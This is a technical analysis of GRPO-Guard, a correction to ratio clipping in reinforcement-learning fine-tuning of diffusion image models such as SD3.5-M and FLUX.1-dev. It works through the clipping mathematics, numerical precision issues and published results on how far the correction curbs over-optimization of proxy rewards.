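A ratio of 1 is 4.7 standard deviations above the typical ratio. If the log-ratio followed this distribution, only about one sample in 800,000 would have a ratio above 1, and even fewer would exceed 1 + ε. Wang, Priye and colleagues measured a median of 0.997264, which matches the calculated value to four decimal places.

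The averaged ratio also makes the old samples look much more representative than they are. A common check is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted samples that would be as informative as the weighted ones. Wang, Priye and colleagues report an effective sample size of 99.99993% of the actual number. For a full ratio with variance exp(λ) − 1, the share is exp(−λ), which is practically zero at λ = 89. The updated model's samples would hardly overlap with the old ones at this step, but the averaged ratios are all within a fraction of a percent of one another.

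The measured variance of the log-ratio was 7.32 × 10⁻⁷, more than twice the predicted 3.31 × 10⁻⁷. This could be because λ differs between latents, which adds to the variance of a pooled batch. A standard deviation of about 0.0013 in λ/D, or 23% of its average, would be enough. Reusing the images could also contribute, because after the first pass, training has moved the model towards the noise in good images and away from the noise in bad ones, so the noise and the mean displacement are no longer independent. With the measured variance, a ratio of 1 is 3.1 standard deviations above the centre instead of 4.7.

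The run also recorded a clip fraction of 0.117, which these averages cannot reproduce. With the calculated centre and spread, practically every sample would fall outside the band at a clip range of 0.0001, and practically none would at 0.01. Only a range close to 0.0034 would give 12%. The mismatch is probably because the averages combine very different updates. The ratio is exactly 1 at the first update after sampling, and the shift builds up over the later ones.

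In a second run, Wang, Priye and colleagues kept each log-ratio within a set number of predicted standard deviations of its predicted centre. This reduced the centre term to 0.000100 and the variance term to 6.12 × 10⁻⁹, which again imply a D of about 16,300. The full path variance fell from 89 to about 1.6, and the shift fell from 4.7 standard deviations to 0.64. The clip fraction fell only to 0.073. The reward was almost the same (−0.0082 against −0.0081), so reaching it did not require such large movements in this small test.

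### What a clip range of 0.0001 permits

Taking the D-th root does not change which ratios are larger than others. Clipping the averaged ratio at 1 ± ε therefore selects the same samples as clipping the full ratio at (1 ± ε)^D. With ε = 0.0001 and D = 65,536, those limits are

(1 + 0.0001)^65,536 ≈ 702 and (1 − 0.0001)^65,536 ≈ 1/702

The logarithm of the full ratio can move by about 6.55 in either direction, so a good sample can become about 700 times as probable before it loses its gradient.

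The original PPO range of 0.8 to 1.2 allows the log-ratio to rise by 0.18. Flow-GRPO uses a much smaller ε but allows the full log-ratio to rise 36 times as far. Matching PPO's upper limit at this latent size would require a clip range of about 0.0000028. An averaged ratio of 1.001 corresponds to a full ratio of more than 10²⁸, although Wang and colleagues regard shifts of up to 0.001 as negligible for the gradient.

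The width of the band also determines how much the shift matters. With PPO's original range, clipping begins while λ is small and the log-ratio is almost centred on zero. At λ = 0.04, for example, 15.6% of full ratios are above 1.2 and 15.5% are below 0.8. With limits of 702 and 1/702, clipping begins only when λ reaches several units, and by then the shift is at least as large as the spread.

The next table gives the probabilities for ε = 0.0001 and D = 65,536, calculated from the normal distribution. The second column shows how far each coordinate's mean typically moves, and the next two give the centre and standard deviation of the averaged log-ratio as multiples of the clip range.

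| λ | Movement per coordinate, % of step noise | Centre / ε | Standard deviation / ε | Below 1 − ε | Above 1 + ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.39 | −0.08 | 0.15 | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% |
| 4 | 0.78 | −0.31 | 0.31 | 1.1% | 0.0009% |
| 9 | 1.17 | −0.69 | 0.46 | 25% | 0.011% |
| 16 | 1.56 | −1.22 | 0.61 | 64% | 0.014% |
| 25 | 1.95 | −1.91 | 0.76 | 88% | 0.007% |

The share of fresh samples below the lower limit rises steeply with λ, but the share above the upper limit stays small. A bigger update widens the distribution in proportion to √λ but lowers its centre in proportion to λ, so beyond a certain point it puts fewer samples above the upper limit. Under this clip range, that point is λ ≈ 13.1, where the centre reaches the lower limit. Even there, only one fresh sample in 6,800 is above 1 + ε.

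Both the width of the band and the shift contribute to this result. At λ = 9, a distribution with the same spread but centred on zero would have 1.4% of samples below the lower limit and 1.4% above the upper limit. The shift raises the share below the lower limit to 25% and reduces the share above the upper limit to 0.011%. At λ = 1, the band is so wide that almost no samples would fall outside it, with or without the shift.

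Narrowing the range would not be enough to make clipping even on both sides, because the first update, which clipping cannot limit, determines λ for the next. If λ has already reached 9, 92% of samples have a full ratio below PPO's lower limit of 0.8, and 6% have one above its upper limit of 1.2. To clip both sides evenly, a trainer would also have to keep the updates small enough for λ to stay well below 1, or correct the centre.

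These probabilities assume that the update did not depend on the sample's noise. This is reasonable for Flow-GRPO with two updates and a single pass over the images, because the images in the second update were not used in the first. Their ratios therefore have the same distribution whatever their advantage. A typical sample becomes less probable whichever way the model's mean moves, so the ratios of both good and bad samples tend to fall below 1.

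Only bad samples lose their gradient below 1 − ε, so clipping then removes gradients that would have pushed the model away from bad images and keeps all those that pull it towards good ones. The low ratio is poor evidence that the model has already learned to avoid the bad image, which is the assumption behind PPO's rule. With several passes over the same images, each sample's own gradient would also affect its ratio, and good samples could reach the upper limit more often than they do in the table.

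### Clipping measured in Flow-GRPO

Wang and colleagues recorded how often ratios in a Flow-GRPO run fell outside each limit at each denoising step. No ratios exceeded 1 + ε at any step. Many fell below 1 − ε, but only at step 8, which they call the final step.

The absence of ratios above the upper limit fits the calculation. Liu and colleagues recommend 48 prompts with 24 images each in the Flow-GRPO instructions, or 1,152 images per round of sampling. With two updates per round, 576 of those images have ratios that can differ from 1. Even at the least favourable λ, we would expect an average of 0.085 images per round to have ratios above the upper limit at a given step, or about one image every 12 rounds. That would look like zero on a plot of percentages.

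The sudden appearance of clipping at one step is also consistent with this explanation, because the share of samples below 1 − ε depends strongly on λ. On the shifted ten-step grid from the earlier example, with equal velocity changes, λ roughly doubles or triples from one late step to the next. If λ is 9 at the last step the trainer uses, 25% of samples fall below 1 − ε there, compared with between 0.1% and 1% at the step before, where λ is between about 3 and 4. These values of λ are illustrative, but any run in which λ is near 9 at the last step would show a similar jump.

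These measurements are more specific than Wang and colleagues' general claim that there is too little clipping at high-noise steps and too much at low-noise steps. The low-noise steps before step 8 also have no substantial clipping, and the excess clipping at step 8 is entirely at the lower limit. No good sample loses its gradient at any step. Clipping affects good and bad samples differently only at step 8, where bad samples with ratios below the lower limit lose their gradients.

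At the other steps, clipping has practically no effect on samples of either sort, and training proceeds as if the objective were r·A. At high-noise steps λ is small, so the log-ratio is nearly centred, and the band is too wide for any sample to leave it. The leftward shift therefore doesn't explain the lack of clipping there. Recentring the ratio would help at step 8 but would not by itself make clipping effective at the noisiest steps. Wang and colleagues find the same in their experiments. High-noise steps still rarely have any clipping after they correct the mean, so they also change the scale of the log-ratio.

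The paper says that clipping fails to remove the gradients of good samples whose ratios exceed 1 + ε, but its measurements contain no such samples. PPO's rule worked as written, but the averaged ratio never exceeded 1 + ε for a good sample, even when the policy had moved too far, so the rule never limited these updates. The paper connects the missing limit with damage seen at every stage of denoising in the trained model. The clip fractions are consistent with that explanation, but they cannot show that the missing clipping caused the damage, because the reward itself also favours flawed images.

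The amount of clipping also varies greatly between training runs. Wang, Priye and colleagues report clip fractions of 96 to 99% for an untuned Flow-GRPO baseline on FLUX.1-dev, so the method does not always clip at only one step.

### Numerical errors that look the same

Ratios can fall below 1 even when the model has not changed. verl-omni's *Common Pitfalls* (2026) describes a run in which the average ratio was about 0.99996 at the first training step, before any change to the weights. About 12% of samples were outside the clip range, all of them below it. The average error of about 0.00004 is 40% of a clip range of 0.0001.

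In that run, the scheduler computed the log-probability from a latent in 32-bit precision, then rounded the latent to bfloat16, a 16-bit format, before storing it. The trainer therefore evaluated a slightly different latent from the one the sampler had used. If rounding changes a coordinate by δ, its log-density changes by a random term and by −δ²/(2s²). The second term has the same form as the effect of moving the mean. It is always negative, so averaging over the latent does not remove it, and its magnitude grows as the step noise shrinks.

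Storing the latents in 32-bit precision, which reduces rounding error, lowered the clip fraction only from 12% to 9% and the estimated KL divergence from 3.6 × 10⁻⁵ to 3.3 × 10⁻⁵. verl-omni attributes the rest to sampling and training with different software, whose attention calculations do not agree exactly. In a configuration without that mismatch, the divergence was about 1 × 10⁻⁶ and the clip fraction about 1%.

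Liu and colleagues similarly warn in the Flow-GRPO instructions that log-probability errors between sampling and training tend to be larger at low-noise steps. They recommend fp16, a more precise 16-bit format, for models that can use it. Some of the shift that Wang and colleagues measured at step 8 could therefore come from numerical error rather than from changes in the model. The instructions include a test that would separate the two causes. With one batch and one update per round, the ratio should be exactly 1 at every step, so any shift comes from the software. Any additional shift in normal training comes from the change in the model.

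## How does GRPO-Guard correct the ratio and the gradients?

GRPO-Guard keeps PPO's clipping rule but changes the ratio being clipped. This change, called RatioNorm, removes the leftward shift from the log-ratio and multiplies the result by the step noise. GRPO-Guard also weights the loss at each denoising step so that a few steps do not dominate the updates to the network.

For each stored denoising step, the trainer works in this order:

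1. It runs the current network on the stored latent to get the mean μ_θ, retrieves the old model's mean μ_old, and subtracts to get the mean displacement d.
2. It computes the log-ratio as before and adds |d|²/(2s²).
3. It multiplies the sum by the step noise s.
4. It exponentiates the result to get the corrected ratio r̂.
5. It puts r̂ and the image's advantage into the clipped objective.
6. It multiplies the outcome by 1/dt. For DanceGRPO, Wang and colleagues give the weight as β/dt, where β = 1 + σ_t²(1 − t)/(2t) is the factor that converts a velocity change into a change in the mean.

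The log-ratio is (z·d)/s − |d|²/(2s²), so the second step cancels the quadratic term and the third cancels the division by s:

log r̂ = s·( log r + |d|²/(2s²) ) = z·d

The corrected log-ratio is therefore the noise that the sampler drew, multiplied coordinate by coordinate with the displacement of the mean and summed.

The correction uses each sample's two means and no batch statistics, so it is exact even for a single image. However, the trainer needs the old mean, an array the size of the latent, as well as the old log-probability, which is a single number.

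Training code that averages the log-ratio over the latent's D coordinates must also average |d|², which makes the corrected log-ratio (z·d)/D. Adding the summed |d|² instead would make the correction D times too large. At λ = 9 and D = 65,536, this would move the centre of the log-ratio from −0.00007 to about 4.5.

### What RatioNorm normalizes

Since z is symmetric around zero, so is z·d. Half of all fresh samples now have ratios above 1, and a sample is as likely to cross the upper limit as the lower one.

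The standard deviation of the log-ratio changes from |d|/s to |d|. It no longer depends on the step noise, but it still depends on how far the model has moved, so doubling an update doubles the spread and puts more samples outside the band. Full standardization would also divide by |d|, giving the log-ratio the same spread regardless of the size of the update.

Wang and colleagues describe the corrected variance as consistent across steps, which is true only if |d| is similar at every step. Since |d| = β·dt·|Δv|, it depends on the step length and the velocity change. With equal velocity changes and Flow-GRPO's noise schedule, |d| is the same at every step of an even grid. On the ten-step grid with a shift of 3, the last step is six times as long as the second, so the spread still differs sixfold, down from 22-fold before the correction.

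Under DanceGRPO's constant noise level, RatioNorm can make the spread of the log-ratios differ more between steps. On an even grid, s is the same at every step, so multiplying by it doesn't change the relative spreads. On the shifted grid, s grows with √dt and is largest at the last steps, where the log-ratios already vary most. With η = 0.3 and equal velocity changes, multiplying by s raises the standard deviation at the last step from 2.8 to 6.9 times that at the second step. Recentring would still help in this setting.

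In a Flow-GRPO run with GRPO-Guard, Wang and colleagues recorded roughly equal shares of ratios above and below the clipping limits, and these shares were more stable from one denoising step to the next. Without GRPO-Guard, ratios crossed the limits only at step 8, and only below the lower limit.

RatioNorm also doesn't cap λ. When Wang, Priye and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on PickScore with RatioNorm, the late-step path variance per coordinate rose to about 3.4 times the 0.002 budget they had set for their own method. Other samples' gradients can still move the model after clipping takes effect.

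The value r̂ is also no longer a ratio of probabilities, because multiplying the ratio's logarithm by s raises the ratio to the power s. This matters little in practice, since the averaged ratio already served mainly to trigger the clip.

### Why the clip range has to change

The step noise is usually below 1, so multiplying by it shrinks the log-ratio. A clip range of 0.0001 would then be too wide at every step. Wang and colleagues reduce it to 0.000002, citing differences in ratio distributions and gradient sizes.

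The change of scale explains only part of this reduction. To be as strict as a range of 0.0001 on the recentred log-ratio, the new range would have to be 0.0001 times the step noise s. On the shifted grid, s falls from 0.74 at the second step to 0.20 at the last, so the equivalent range falls from 0.000074 to 0.00002. The chosen range is 37 times narrower than the first of these values and 10 times narrower than the second. GRPO-Guard therefore also clips much more strictly than Flow-GRPO, so the difference between their results cannot be attributed entirely to the corrected shape of the distribution.

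For the PickScore task, Wang and colleagues use a clip range of 0.000004 because they see less reward hacking on this task. They call this a smaller clip range, but it is twice as wide as 0.000002, and a wider range does fit their reason.

To illustrate both effects, suppose a step has s = 0.2 and |d| = 0.6, so that λ = 9, in a latent with D = 65,536. Suppose also that a good image has z·d = 1.2 and a bad image has z·d = −1.2, which are two standard deviations above and below the mean. The shift |d|²/(2s²) is 0.36/0.08 = 4.5.

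| Quantity | Good image | Bad image |
|---|---|---|
| z·d | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Full log-ratio, (z·d)/s − 4.5 | 6 − 4.5 = 1.5 | −6 − 4.5 = −10.5 |
| Averaged ratio in Flow-GRPO | 1.000023 | 0.999840 |
| Outcome with a range of 0.0001 | gradient kept | gradient removed |
| Corrected log-ratio, 0.2 × (log r + 4.5) | 1.2 | −1.2 |
| Averaged ratio with RatioNorm | 1.000018 | 0.999982 |
| Outcome with a range of 0.000002 | gradient removed | gradient removed |

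The two images have equally extreme noise, and RatioNorm, unlike Flow-GRPO, treats them alike. Both lose their gradients because the range is narrower than 0.00002. A range of 0.00002 would only compensate for the multiplication by s, and both images would keep their gradients.

The next table shows the share of fresh samples that fall outside the band, calculated from the normal distribution for the same step noise and latent size.

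| Size of d | λ | Flow-GRPO, below the band | Flow-GRPO, above the band | GRPO-Guard, on each side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.06 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 0.4% |
| 0.1 | 0.25 | practically 0 | practically 0 | 9.5% |
| 0.2 | 1 | under 0.0001% | under 0.0001% | 26% |
| 0.6 | 9 | 25% | 0.011% | 41% |

GRPO-Guard starts clipping at movements too small for Flow-GRPO's band to clip. The last column depends only on |d|, so it would be the same for any step noise. Each image can lose its gradient on only one side of the clipping band, so when ratios don't depend on the advantage, each figure in that column is also the share of all samples that lose their gradients.

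### Five ways to scale the gradient

Changing the log-ratio also changes its gradient, which differs across denoising steps too. Without clipping, the gradient of r·A is A·r·∇log r. The ratio r stays very close to 1, so the gradient's size depends mostly on ∇log r.

For the ordinary log-ratio, the derivative with respect to the mean is (x_next − μ_θ)/s². The sample is x_next = μ_old + s·z, which makes this (s·z − d)/s². The mean in turn depends on the network's velocity through the factor β·dt. (The factor is negative for a sampler that runs towards the image, which doesn't affect the size.) Multiplying the two gives the gradient scale, the quantity that multiplies the advantage and the velocity's own gradient ∇v:

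β·dt·(s·z − d)/s² = β·dt·(z − d/s)/s

The corrected log-ratio z·d has the simpler derivative z, so its gradient scale is β·dt·z. The table gives the scales of the five variants that Wang and colleagues compare, all in the same form. Its last column shows how much each scale differs in size between the second and last steps of the shifted grid, at the first update on a batch under Flow-GRPO's schedule.

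| Variant | Log-ratio | Loss weight | Gradient scale | Difference at first update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flow-GRPO | log r | 1 | β·dt·(z − d/s)/s | 22-fold |
| TempFlow-GRPO's weighting | log r | s | β·dt·(z − d/s) | 6-fold |
| Mean correction only | (z·d)/s | 1 | β·dt·z/s | 22-fold |
| RatioNorm | z·d | 1 | β·dt·z | 6-fold |
| GRPO-Guard | z·d | 1/dt | β·z | none |

In Flow-GRPO, dividing by s makes gradients largest where the sampler adds the least noise. At the first update, d is zero and their scale is proportional to √(dt·(1 − t)/t). The same factor makes √λ vary between steps, so the steps where the ratio is most sensitive to a change in the network also change the network most.

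The weighting in the second row comes from *TempFlow-GRPO*, which predates GRPO-Guard. In it, He, Fu and colleagues (2025) argued that training should concentrate on the steps that affect the finished image most. They added noise at one denoising step at a time, kept the others deterministic, and measured how much the PickScore reward varied across 24 images for each of 200 prompts. The variation peaked in the first three steps and fell almost to zero in the last ones. It closely followed the step noise, so they multiplied each step's loss by s, rescaled to average 1.

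In an ablation on GenEval, the score after 1,200 training steps was 0.92 with this weighting and 0.82 without it. The full method also branches several images from the same intermediate latent, so that differences in their rewards come from the noise at a single step.

The weighting mostly offsets Flow-GRPO's bias towards the late steps, though He and colleagues describe it as giving priority to the early, noisy ones. The first-update scale becomes β·dt·z, which is equal across steps on an evenly spaced grid. On the shifted grid, the last step's scale is still six times that of the second.

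At the first update on each batch, d is zero and both scales reduce to β·dt·z, so RatioNorm and TempFlow-GRPO's weighting give the same gradient up to a constant factor. This factor comes from He and colleagues' rescaling of the weights, and an optimizer that normalizes gradients, such as Adam, largely cancels it. The methods differ only from the second update on, when RatioNorm drops the term d/s and clips by a different rule. With two updates per batch, as in Flow-GRPO, they differ in half of the updates. Wang and colleagues found that TempFlow-GRPO's weighting led to over-optimization sooner, so this difference must come from the later updates or from different training settings.

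Correcting only the mean also gives the same first update as Flow-GRPO. It still divides by s, so the 22-fold difference between steps remains.

### The weight for step length

RatioNorm leaves the factor dt in the gradient scale, so long steps still contribute more to the gradient. Wang and colleagues argue that training can then fit one noise level at the expense of the others, so they divide the loss by dt. On the shifted grid, the resulting weight, 1/dt, is 24 at the second step and 4 at the last. The weight multiplies the objective after clipping, so it doesn't affect which samples lose their gradients.

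At the first update, the complete GRPO-Guard method is the same as Flow-GRPO with each step's loss multiplied by s/dt. On the shifted grid, this weight falls from about 18 at the second step to 0.8 at the last. GRPO-Guard therefore moves training further towards the noisy early steps than TempFlow-GRPO does, even though its stated aim is balance.

Wang and colleagues measured the size of the policy gradient at each denoising step. It varied about 20-fold in Flow-GRPO and about 2.5-fold with GRPO-Guard. The 20-fold variation is close to the 22-fold difference calculated for the shifted grid, though that calculation compares only two steps of an example grid and ignores the network's own gradient. The 2.5-fold variation cannot come from the gradient scale, because β·z has the same typical size at every step. It probably arises because the network's output is more sensitive to its weights at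 some noise levels than at others.

For DanceGRPO, β is not constant, and the published weight of β/dt doesn't cancel it. Multiplying β·dt·z by β/dt gives β²·z, whereas equal scales would require a weight of 1/(β·dt). With η = 0.3, β rises from 1.005 at t = 0.9 to 1.405 at t = 0.1, so β² roughly doubles. Using 1/dt alone would leave only a 1.4-fold difference. The formula may be a misprint. Implementing it as printed gives extra weight to low-noise steps, though the effect is small next to a 20-fold imbalance.

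### Dropping the displacement term

From the second update on, Flow-GRPO's gradient contains z − d/s, while RatioNorm's contains only z. Multiplying z − d/s by s gives s·z − d, the distance from the current mean to the sample. For a good image, Flow-GRPO's gradient moves the mean towards the sample and weakens as the mean gets closer. For a bad image, it moves the mean away from the sample and grows stronger as the distance increases.

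RatioNorm removes both effects. A good image pulls the mean in the direction of its noise with constant strength, however close the mean already is. A bad image pushes the mean in the opposite direction, also with constant strength, so the push no longer grows as the mean moves away. In both cases, only clipping now stops the sample's own gradient.

A calculation shows roughly how large the term is. He et al. show that if the reward depends only on the noise at one step, and does so linearly, the average of A·z has length 1 at every step. Good and bad images each contribute half of it. If the model has already moved by √λ units of step noise in the direction that raises the reward, then in Flow-GRPO the good images contribute about 0.5 − 0.4√λ and the bad images about 0.5 + 0.4√λ.

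At λ = 1, the good images contribute 0.1 and the bad ones contribute 0.9. Above λ ≈ 1.6, the model has passed most of the good samples, and their net gradient pulls it back. With RatioNorm, both contributions stay at 0.5.

The total is 1 with or without the displacement term, because advantages average zero within a group. The term therefore matters mainly when clipping removes more samples of one kind than the other. In this idealized case, Flow-GRPO's one-sided clipping at λ = 9 would restrain the model, because it removes some of the outward push from bad images and keeps the inward pull from good ones. This is hard to reconcile with Wang and colleagues' explanation of over-optimization. But real displacements also contain the effects of other images and prompts, so the calculation doesn't establish what happens in training.

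Wang and colleagues consider the gradient "more accurate" without the displacement term, which is true when the log-ratio is averaged but not when the full likelihood ratio is used. If every image had the same reward, there would be nothing to learn, and the average gradient should be zero. With the full likelihood ratio as a weight, the average of r·(s·z − d) is exactly zero, so the displacement term is necessary. With the averaged ratio, every weight is nearly 1, so the average of z is already zero and the displacement term adds an unwanted −d. RatioNorm removes this error, which arises when code averages the log-ratio but still uses the gradient of the full density.

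### The verl-omni implementation

The verl-omni library offers GRPO-Guard as an alternative loss for its Flow-GRPO trainer. Sampling, rewards and advantages stay the same, and users can still add a KL penalty. The formulas in verl-omni's documentation match those in the paper. The code averages |d|² over the latent's channels and spatial positions to match the averaged log-ratio, multiplies by s, and weights the loss by 1/dt. The suggested clip range is also 0.000002. The documented loss has no β/dt variant for DanceGRPO, and Flow-GRPO doesn't need one because β is constant in its noise schedule.

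The documentation's explanation differs from the paper's and doesn't fit the formula. It attributes the problem to using a single noise sample per denoising step, which it says makes the ratio numerically unbalanced. But a single noise sample causes the random part of the log-ratio, z·d, which RatioNorm keeps. The documentation also says the added term "explicitly penalises drift" from the old mean. The ordinary log-ratio already contains −|d|²/(2s²), which discourages drift when the advantage is positive and encourages it when the advantage is negative. RatioNorm adds |d|²/(2s²) back, which cancels both effects.

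The documented formulas also do not specify whether the trainer differentiates the added term or treats it as a constant. This choice changes the gradient but not the ratio's value, so clipping is unaffected. If the trainer differentiates the term, the gradient scale before the step-length weight is β·dt·z, as in the paper. If it treats the term as a constant, the displacement remains and the scale is β·dt·(z − d/s), the same as with TempFlow-GRPO's weighting.

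The library also computes this averaged quantity, |d|²/(2s²) divided by D, for the Flow-DPPO loss. According to verl-omni, the trainer then compares it with a threshold instead of adding it to the log-ratio.

An example run in verl-omni's *GRPO-Guard Trainer* (2026) uses the method to train Qwen-Image, a model that Wang and colleagues did not test, to write requested text into images. It keeps the clip range of 0.000002, but that value may not carry over between models or image sizes. If every coordinate of the mean moves by m, the averaged log-ratio has a standard deviation of m/√D, where D is the number of coordinates. Doubling an image's width and height quadruples D and halves the standard deviation, so the same clip range becomes twice as loose.

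Numerical errors also matter more when the range is this narrow. RatioNorm removes only the shift caused by a difference between the two means, so the shift caused by rounding stored latents remains. In verl-omni's run with that fault, 32-bit storage reduced the estimated KL divergence by about 0.000003. If that difference was a shift in the log-ratio, multiplying it by a step noise between 0.2 and 0.7 gives 0.0000006 to 0.000002. At the upper end, rounding alone would move a typical ratio to the edge of the range.

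## How much over-optimization did GRPO-Guard prevent?

Wang and colleagues made five comparisons between GRPO-Guard and an uncorrected baseline. GRPO-Guard prevented nearly all of the measured loss of image quality in three comparisons and less than a third in a fourth. In the fifth, the quality scores rose with or without the correction. The two models in each comparison had almost the same proxy score, so GRPO-Guard did not protect quality merely by learning less of the task. But the corrected runs also used lower learning rates, a much narrower clip range and different step weights, so it is hard to tell how much of the benefit came from correcting the clipping.

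### Models, tasks and settings

Wang and colleagues compared GRPO-Guard with Flow-GRPO on SD3.5-M and with DanceGRPO on FLUX.1-dev. They trained SD3.5-M on GenEval, PickScore, and accuracy at writing requested text as proxy rewards, and FLUX.1-dev on only GenEval and text accuracy. They took the prompts from the Flow-GRPO experiments.

Every run used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains a small correction to them. In place of a weight matrix W, the model uses

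W + (64/32)·P·Q

where P has 32 columns and Q has 32 rows. LoRA restricts the kind of change that training can make, but it doesn't limit the size of the change. None of the main runs had a KL penalty.

The baselines and the corrected runs differed in three settings besides the ratio itself.

| Setting | Both baselines | GRPO-Guard, SD3.5-M | GRPO-Guard, FLUX.1-dev |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning rate | 0.0003 | 0.0001 | 0.0002 |
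| Clip range | 0.0001 | 0.000002 (0.000004 for PickScore) | 0.000002 |
| Weight of each step's loss | 1 | 1/dt | β/dt |

The gold score combines HPSv2, ImageReward and UnifiedReward. All three rate images made from PickScore's validation prompts, whatever the model trained on. The gold score therefore shows whether training on a narrow task, such as counting objects, spoils images for ordinary prompts. Wang and colleagues divide each score by the original model's score and average the three results, which gives the original model an average of 1. For SD3.5-M after text training with Flow-GRPO, the calculation is

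(0.274/0.293 + 0.82/1.06 + 3.07/3.31) / 3 = 0.88

### Quality at nearly equal reward

The next table gives the published scores. The SD3.5-M scores come from step 1,860 of the GenEval runs, step 1,020 of the PickScore runs and step 480 of the text runs. The FLUX.1-dev scores come from steps 1,260 and 540.

| Model | Trained on | Method | GenEval | PickScore | Text accuracy | HPSv2 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | Gold average |
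|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M | – | original model | 0.63 | 21.5 | 0.58 | 0.293 | 1.06 | 3.31 | 1.00 |
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | Flow-GRPO | 0.94 | 20.4 | 0.59 | 0.236 | 0.85 | 3.05 | 0.84 |
| SD3.5-M | GenEval | GRPO-Guard | 0.95 | 20.9 | 0.71 | 0.254 | 0.87 | 3.22 | 0.89 |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | Flow-GRPO | 0.67 | 23.1 | 0.64 | 0.329 | 1.40 | 3.46 | 1.16 |
| SD3.5-M | PickScore | GRPO-Guard | 0.70 | 23.3 | 0.68 | 0.337 | 1.47 | 3.54 | 1.20 |
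| SD3.5-M | Text | Flow-GRPO | 0.52 | 20.8 | 0.94 | 0.274 | 0.82 | 3.07 | 0.88 |
| SD3.5-M | Text | GRPO-Guard | 0.65 | 21.3 | 0.93 | 0.286 | 1.06 | 3.29 | 0.99 |
| FLUX.1-dev | – | original model | 0.63 | 21.6 | 0.60 | 0.302 | 1.01 | 3.31 | 1.00 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | DanceGRPO | 0.80 | 21.2 | 0.60 | 0.269 | 0.79 | 3.18 | 0.88 |
| FLUX.1-dev | GenEval | GRPO-Guard | 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.63 | 0.300 | 1.08 | 3.35 | 1.02 |
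| FLUX.1-dev | Text | DanceGRPO | 0.63 | 21.5 | 0.90 | 0.293 | 0.93 | 3.25 | 0.96 |
| FLUX.1-dev | Text | GRPO-Guard | 0.64 | 21.8 | 0.89 | 0.304 | 1.07 | 3.35 | 1.02 |

On SD3.5-M text rendering, GRPO-Guard scored one point lower than Flow-GRPO on text accuracy but kept its gold average at 0.99, while Flow-GRPO's fell to 0.88. On FLUX.1-dev, both corrected models finished slightly above the original. On SD3.5-M GenEval, the corrected model averaged 0.89, better than Flow-GRPO's 0.84 but still well below the original model.

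Dividing GRPO-Guard's improvement over the baseline by the baseline's drop in gold score gives the share of that drop it prevented. A value of 100% means the corrected model finished with the same gold score as the original. The PickScore runs have no entry because their gold scores didn't fall.

| Comparison | HPSv2 | ImageReward | UnifiedReward | Gold average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD3.5-M, GenEval | 32% | 10% | 65% | 28% |
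| SD3.5-M, text | 63% | 100% | 92% | 92% |
| FLUX.1-dev, GenEval | 94% | over 100% | over 100% | over 100% |
| FLUX.1-dev, text | over 100% | over 100% | over 100% | over 100% |

The scorers agree on the direction but not on the amount. For SD3.5-M trained on GenEval, the estimate ranges from 10% to 65%.

ImageReward accounts for about two thirds of GRPO-Guard's gain in the gold average in the text comparison on SD3.5-M and in both comparisons on FLUX.1-dev. Part of this influence comes from dividing ImageReward scores by the original model's score. ImageReward scores can be negative and their zero point is arbitrary, so the result depends on where zero is set. Adding 1 to every ImageReward score would leave all rankings unchanged, but it would raise Flow-GRPO's gold average on the text task from 0.88 to 0.92, while GRPO-Guard's would stay at 0.99.

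The evidence that GRPO-Guard outperforms Flow-GRPO is stronger than the evidence for how large the difference is. GRPO-Guard scores higher on all three gold measures in all five comparisons. It also does better on every task that the model was not trained for. For example, after text training, SD3.5-M's GenEval score fell from 0.63 to 0.52 with Flow-GRPO but rose to 0.65 with GRPO-Guard. However, the published scores have no error bars, and some of the differences are small.

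Wang and colleagues print that GenEval difference as 0.07, but the scores of 0.52 and 0.65 differ by 0.13. They also print a PickScore gain of 0.4 for the SD3.5-M GenEval run, but the scores differ by 0.5, which could be rounding. For the FLUX.1-dev text run, they print an HPSv2 gain of 0.009, but the scores differ by 0.011. These errors don't affect the gold averages, which follow from the individual scores to within rounding.

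Training on PickScore raised the gold average to 1.16 with Flow-GRPO and 1.20 with GRPO-Guard. By these measures, neither run over-optimized. However, PickScore, HPSv2 and ImageReward are all models of human preference and may miss the same flaws.

### What the images show

The damage looks worse in the example images than in the scores. Wang and colleagues describe the baseline images as unusable in practice, although the damaged models' average gold scores fell by only 4 to 16%. The DanceGRPO images have horizontal and vertical stripes. In the text-rendering run on SD3.5-M, image quality began to fall around the middle of training. The lettering took up more and more of the picture until the images no longer reflected the rest of the prompt. GRPO-Guard's images stayed close to the original model's in quality while the text became more accurate.

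Human evaluators also compared 100 pairs of the two methods' images for GenEval and for text rendering, judging image quality, agreement with the prompt, and overall quality. Wang and colleagues report a clear advantage for GRPO-Guard in image quality and overall quality, and on the project page they also claim an advantage in agreement with the prompt. They give the shares of wins, ties and losses only in a chart, and they don't say how they chose the pairs, how many people took part, or whether the evaluators knew which method had made each image.

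A sample of 100 pairs can establish only a large preference. Without ties, GRPO-Guard would need at least 61 wins to rule out an even split at the usual 5% significance level. The comparison is still useful because it doesn't depend on another learned scorer, but it leaves out the PickScore task, where independent judgments would have helped most.

Flow-GRPO's images from the PickScore run have distorted body proportions and almost identical faces across random seeds. GRPO-Guard's examples have more varied faces and more realistic bodies. The Flow-GRPO paper had already reported the same loss of diversity in PickScore training without a KL penalty.

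The evidence that GRPO-Guard preserves diversity consists of selected images. Wang and colleagues report no diversity metric, such as the average difference between images that a model generates from the same prompt with different seeds. Their gold score doesn't measure diversity either, because it rates each image separately, so a model that drew the same attractive face every time could get a high score. Pairwise human comparisons have the same weakness if each evaluator sees only one image from each model. At least one of the paper's example prompts is also a poor test of facial diversity, because it names a particular actress, whose face should look similar in every image.

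### Component by component

To test the parts of GRPO-Guard separately, Wang and colleagues trained SD3.5-M on text rendering for 480 steps with each of five setups: unmodified Flow-GRPO, TempFlow-GRPO's weighting, mean correction only, RatioNorm, and the complete GRPO-Guard.

Correcting the mean considerably reduced the decline in the gold score, and RatioNorm reduced it further. RatioNorm also slowed the growth of the proxy score slightly, which Wang and colleagues attribute to clipping more samples with high advantages. Adding the weight for step length restored some of that growth and kept the gold score from falling much. TempFlow-GRPO's weighting raised the proxy score fastest, but the gold score started to fall much earlier and fell quickly. Wang and colleagues show these results as training curves, without a table of final scores, and don't state whether all five variants used the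 same learning rate and clip range.

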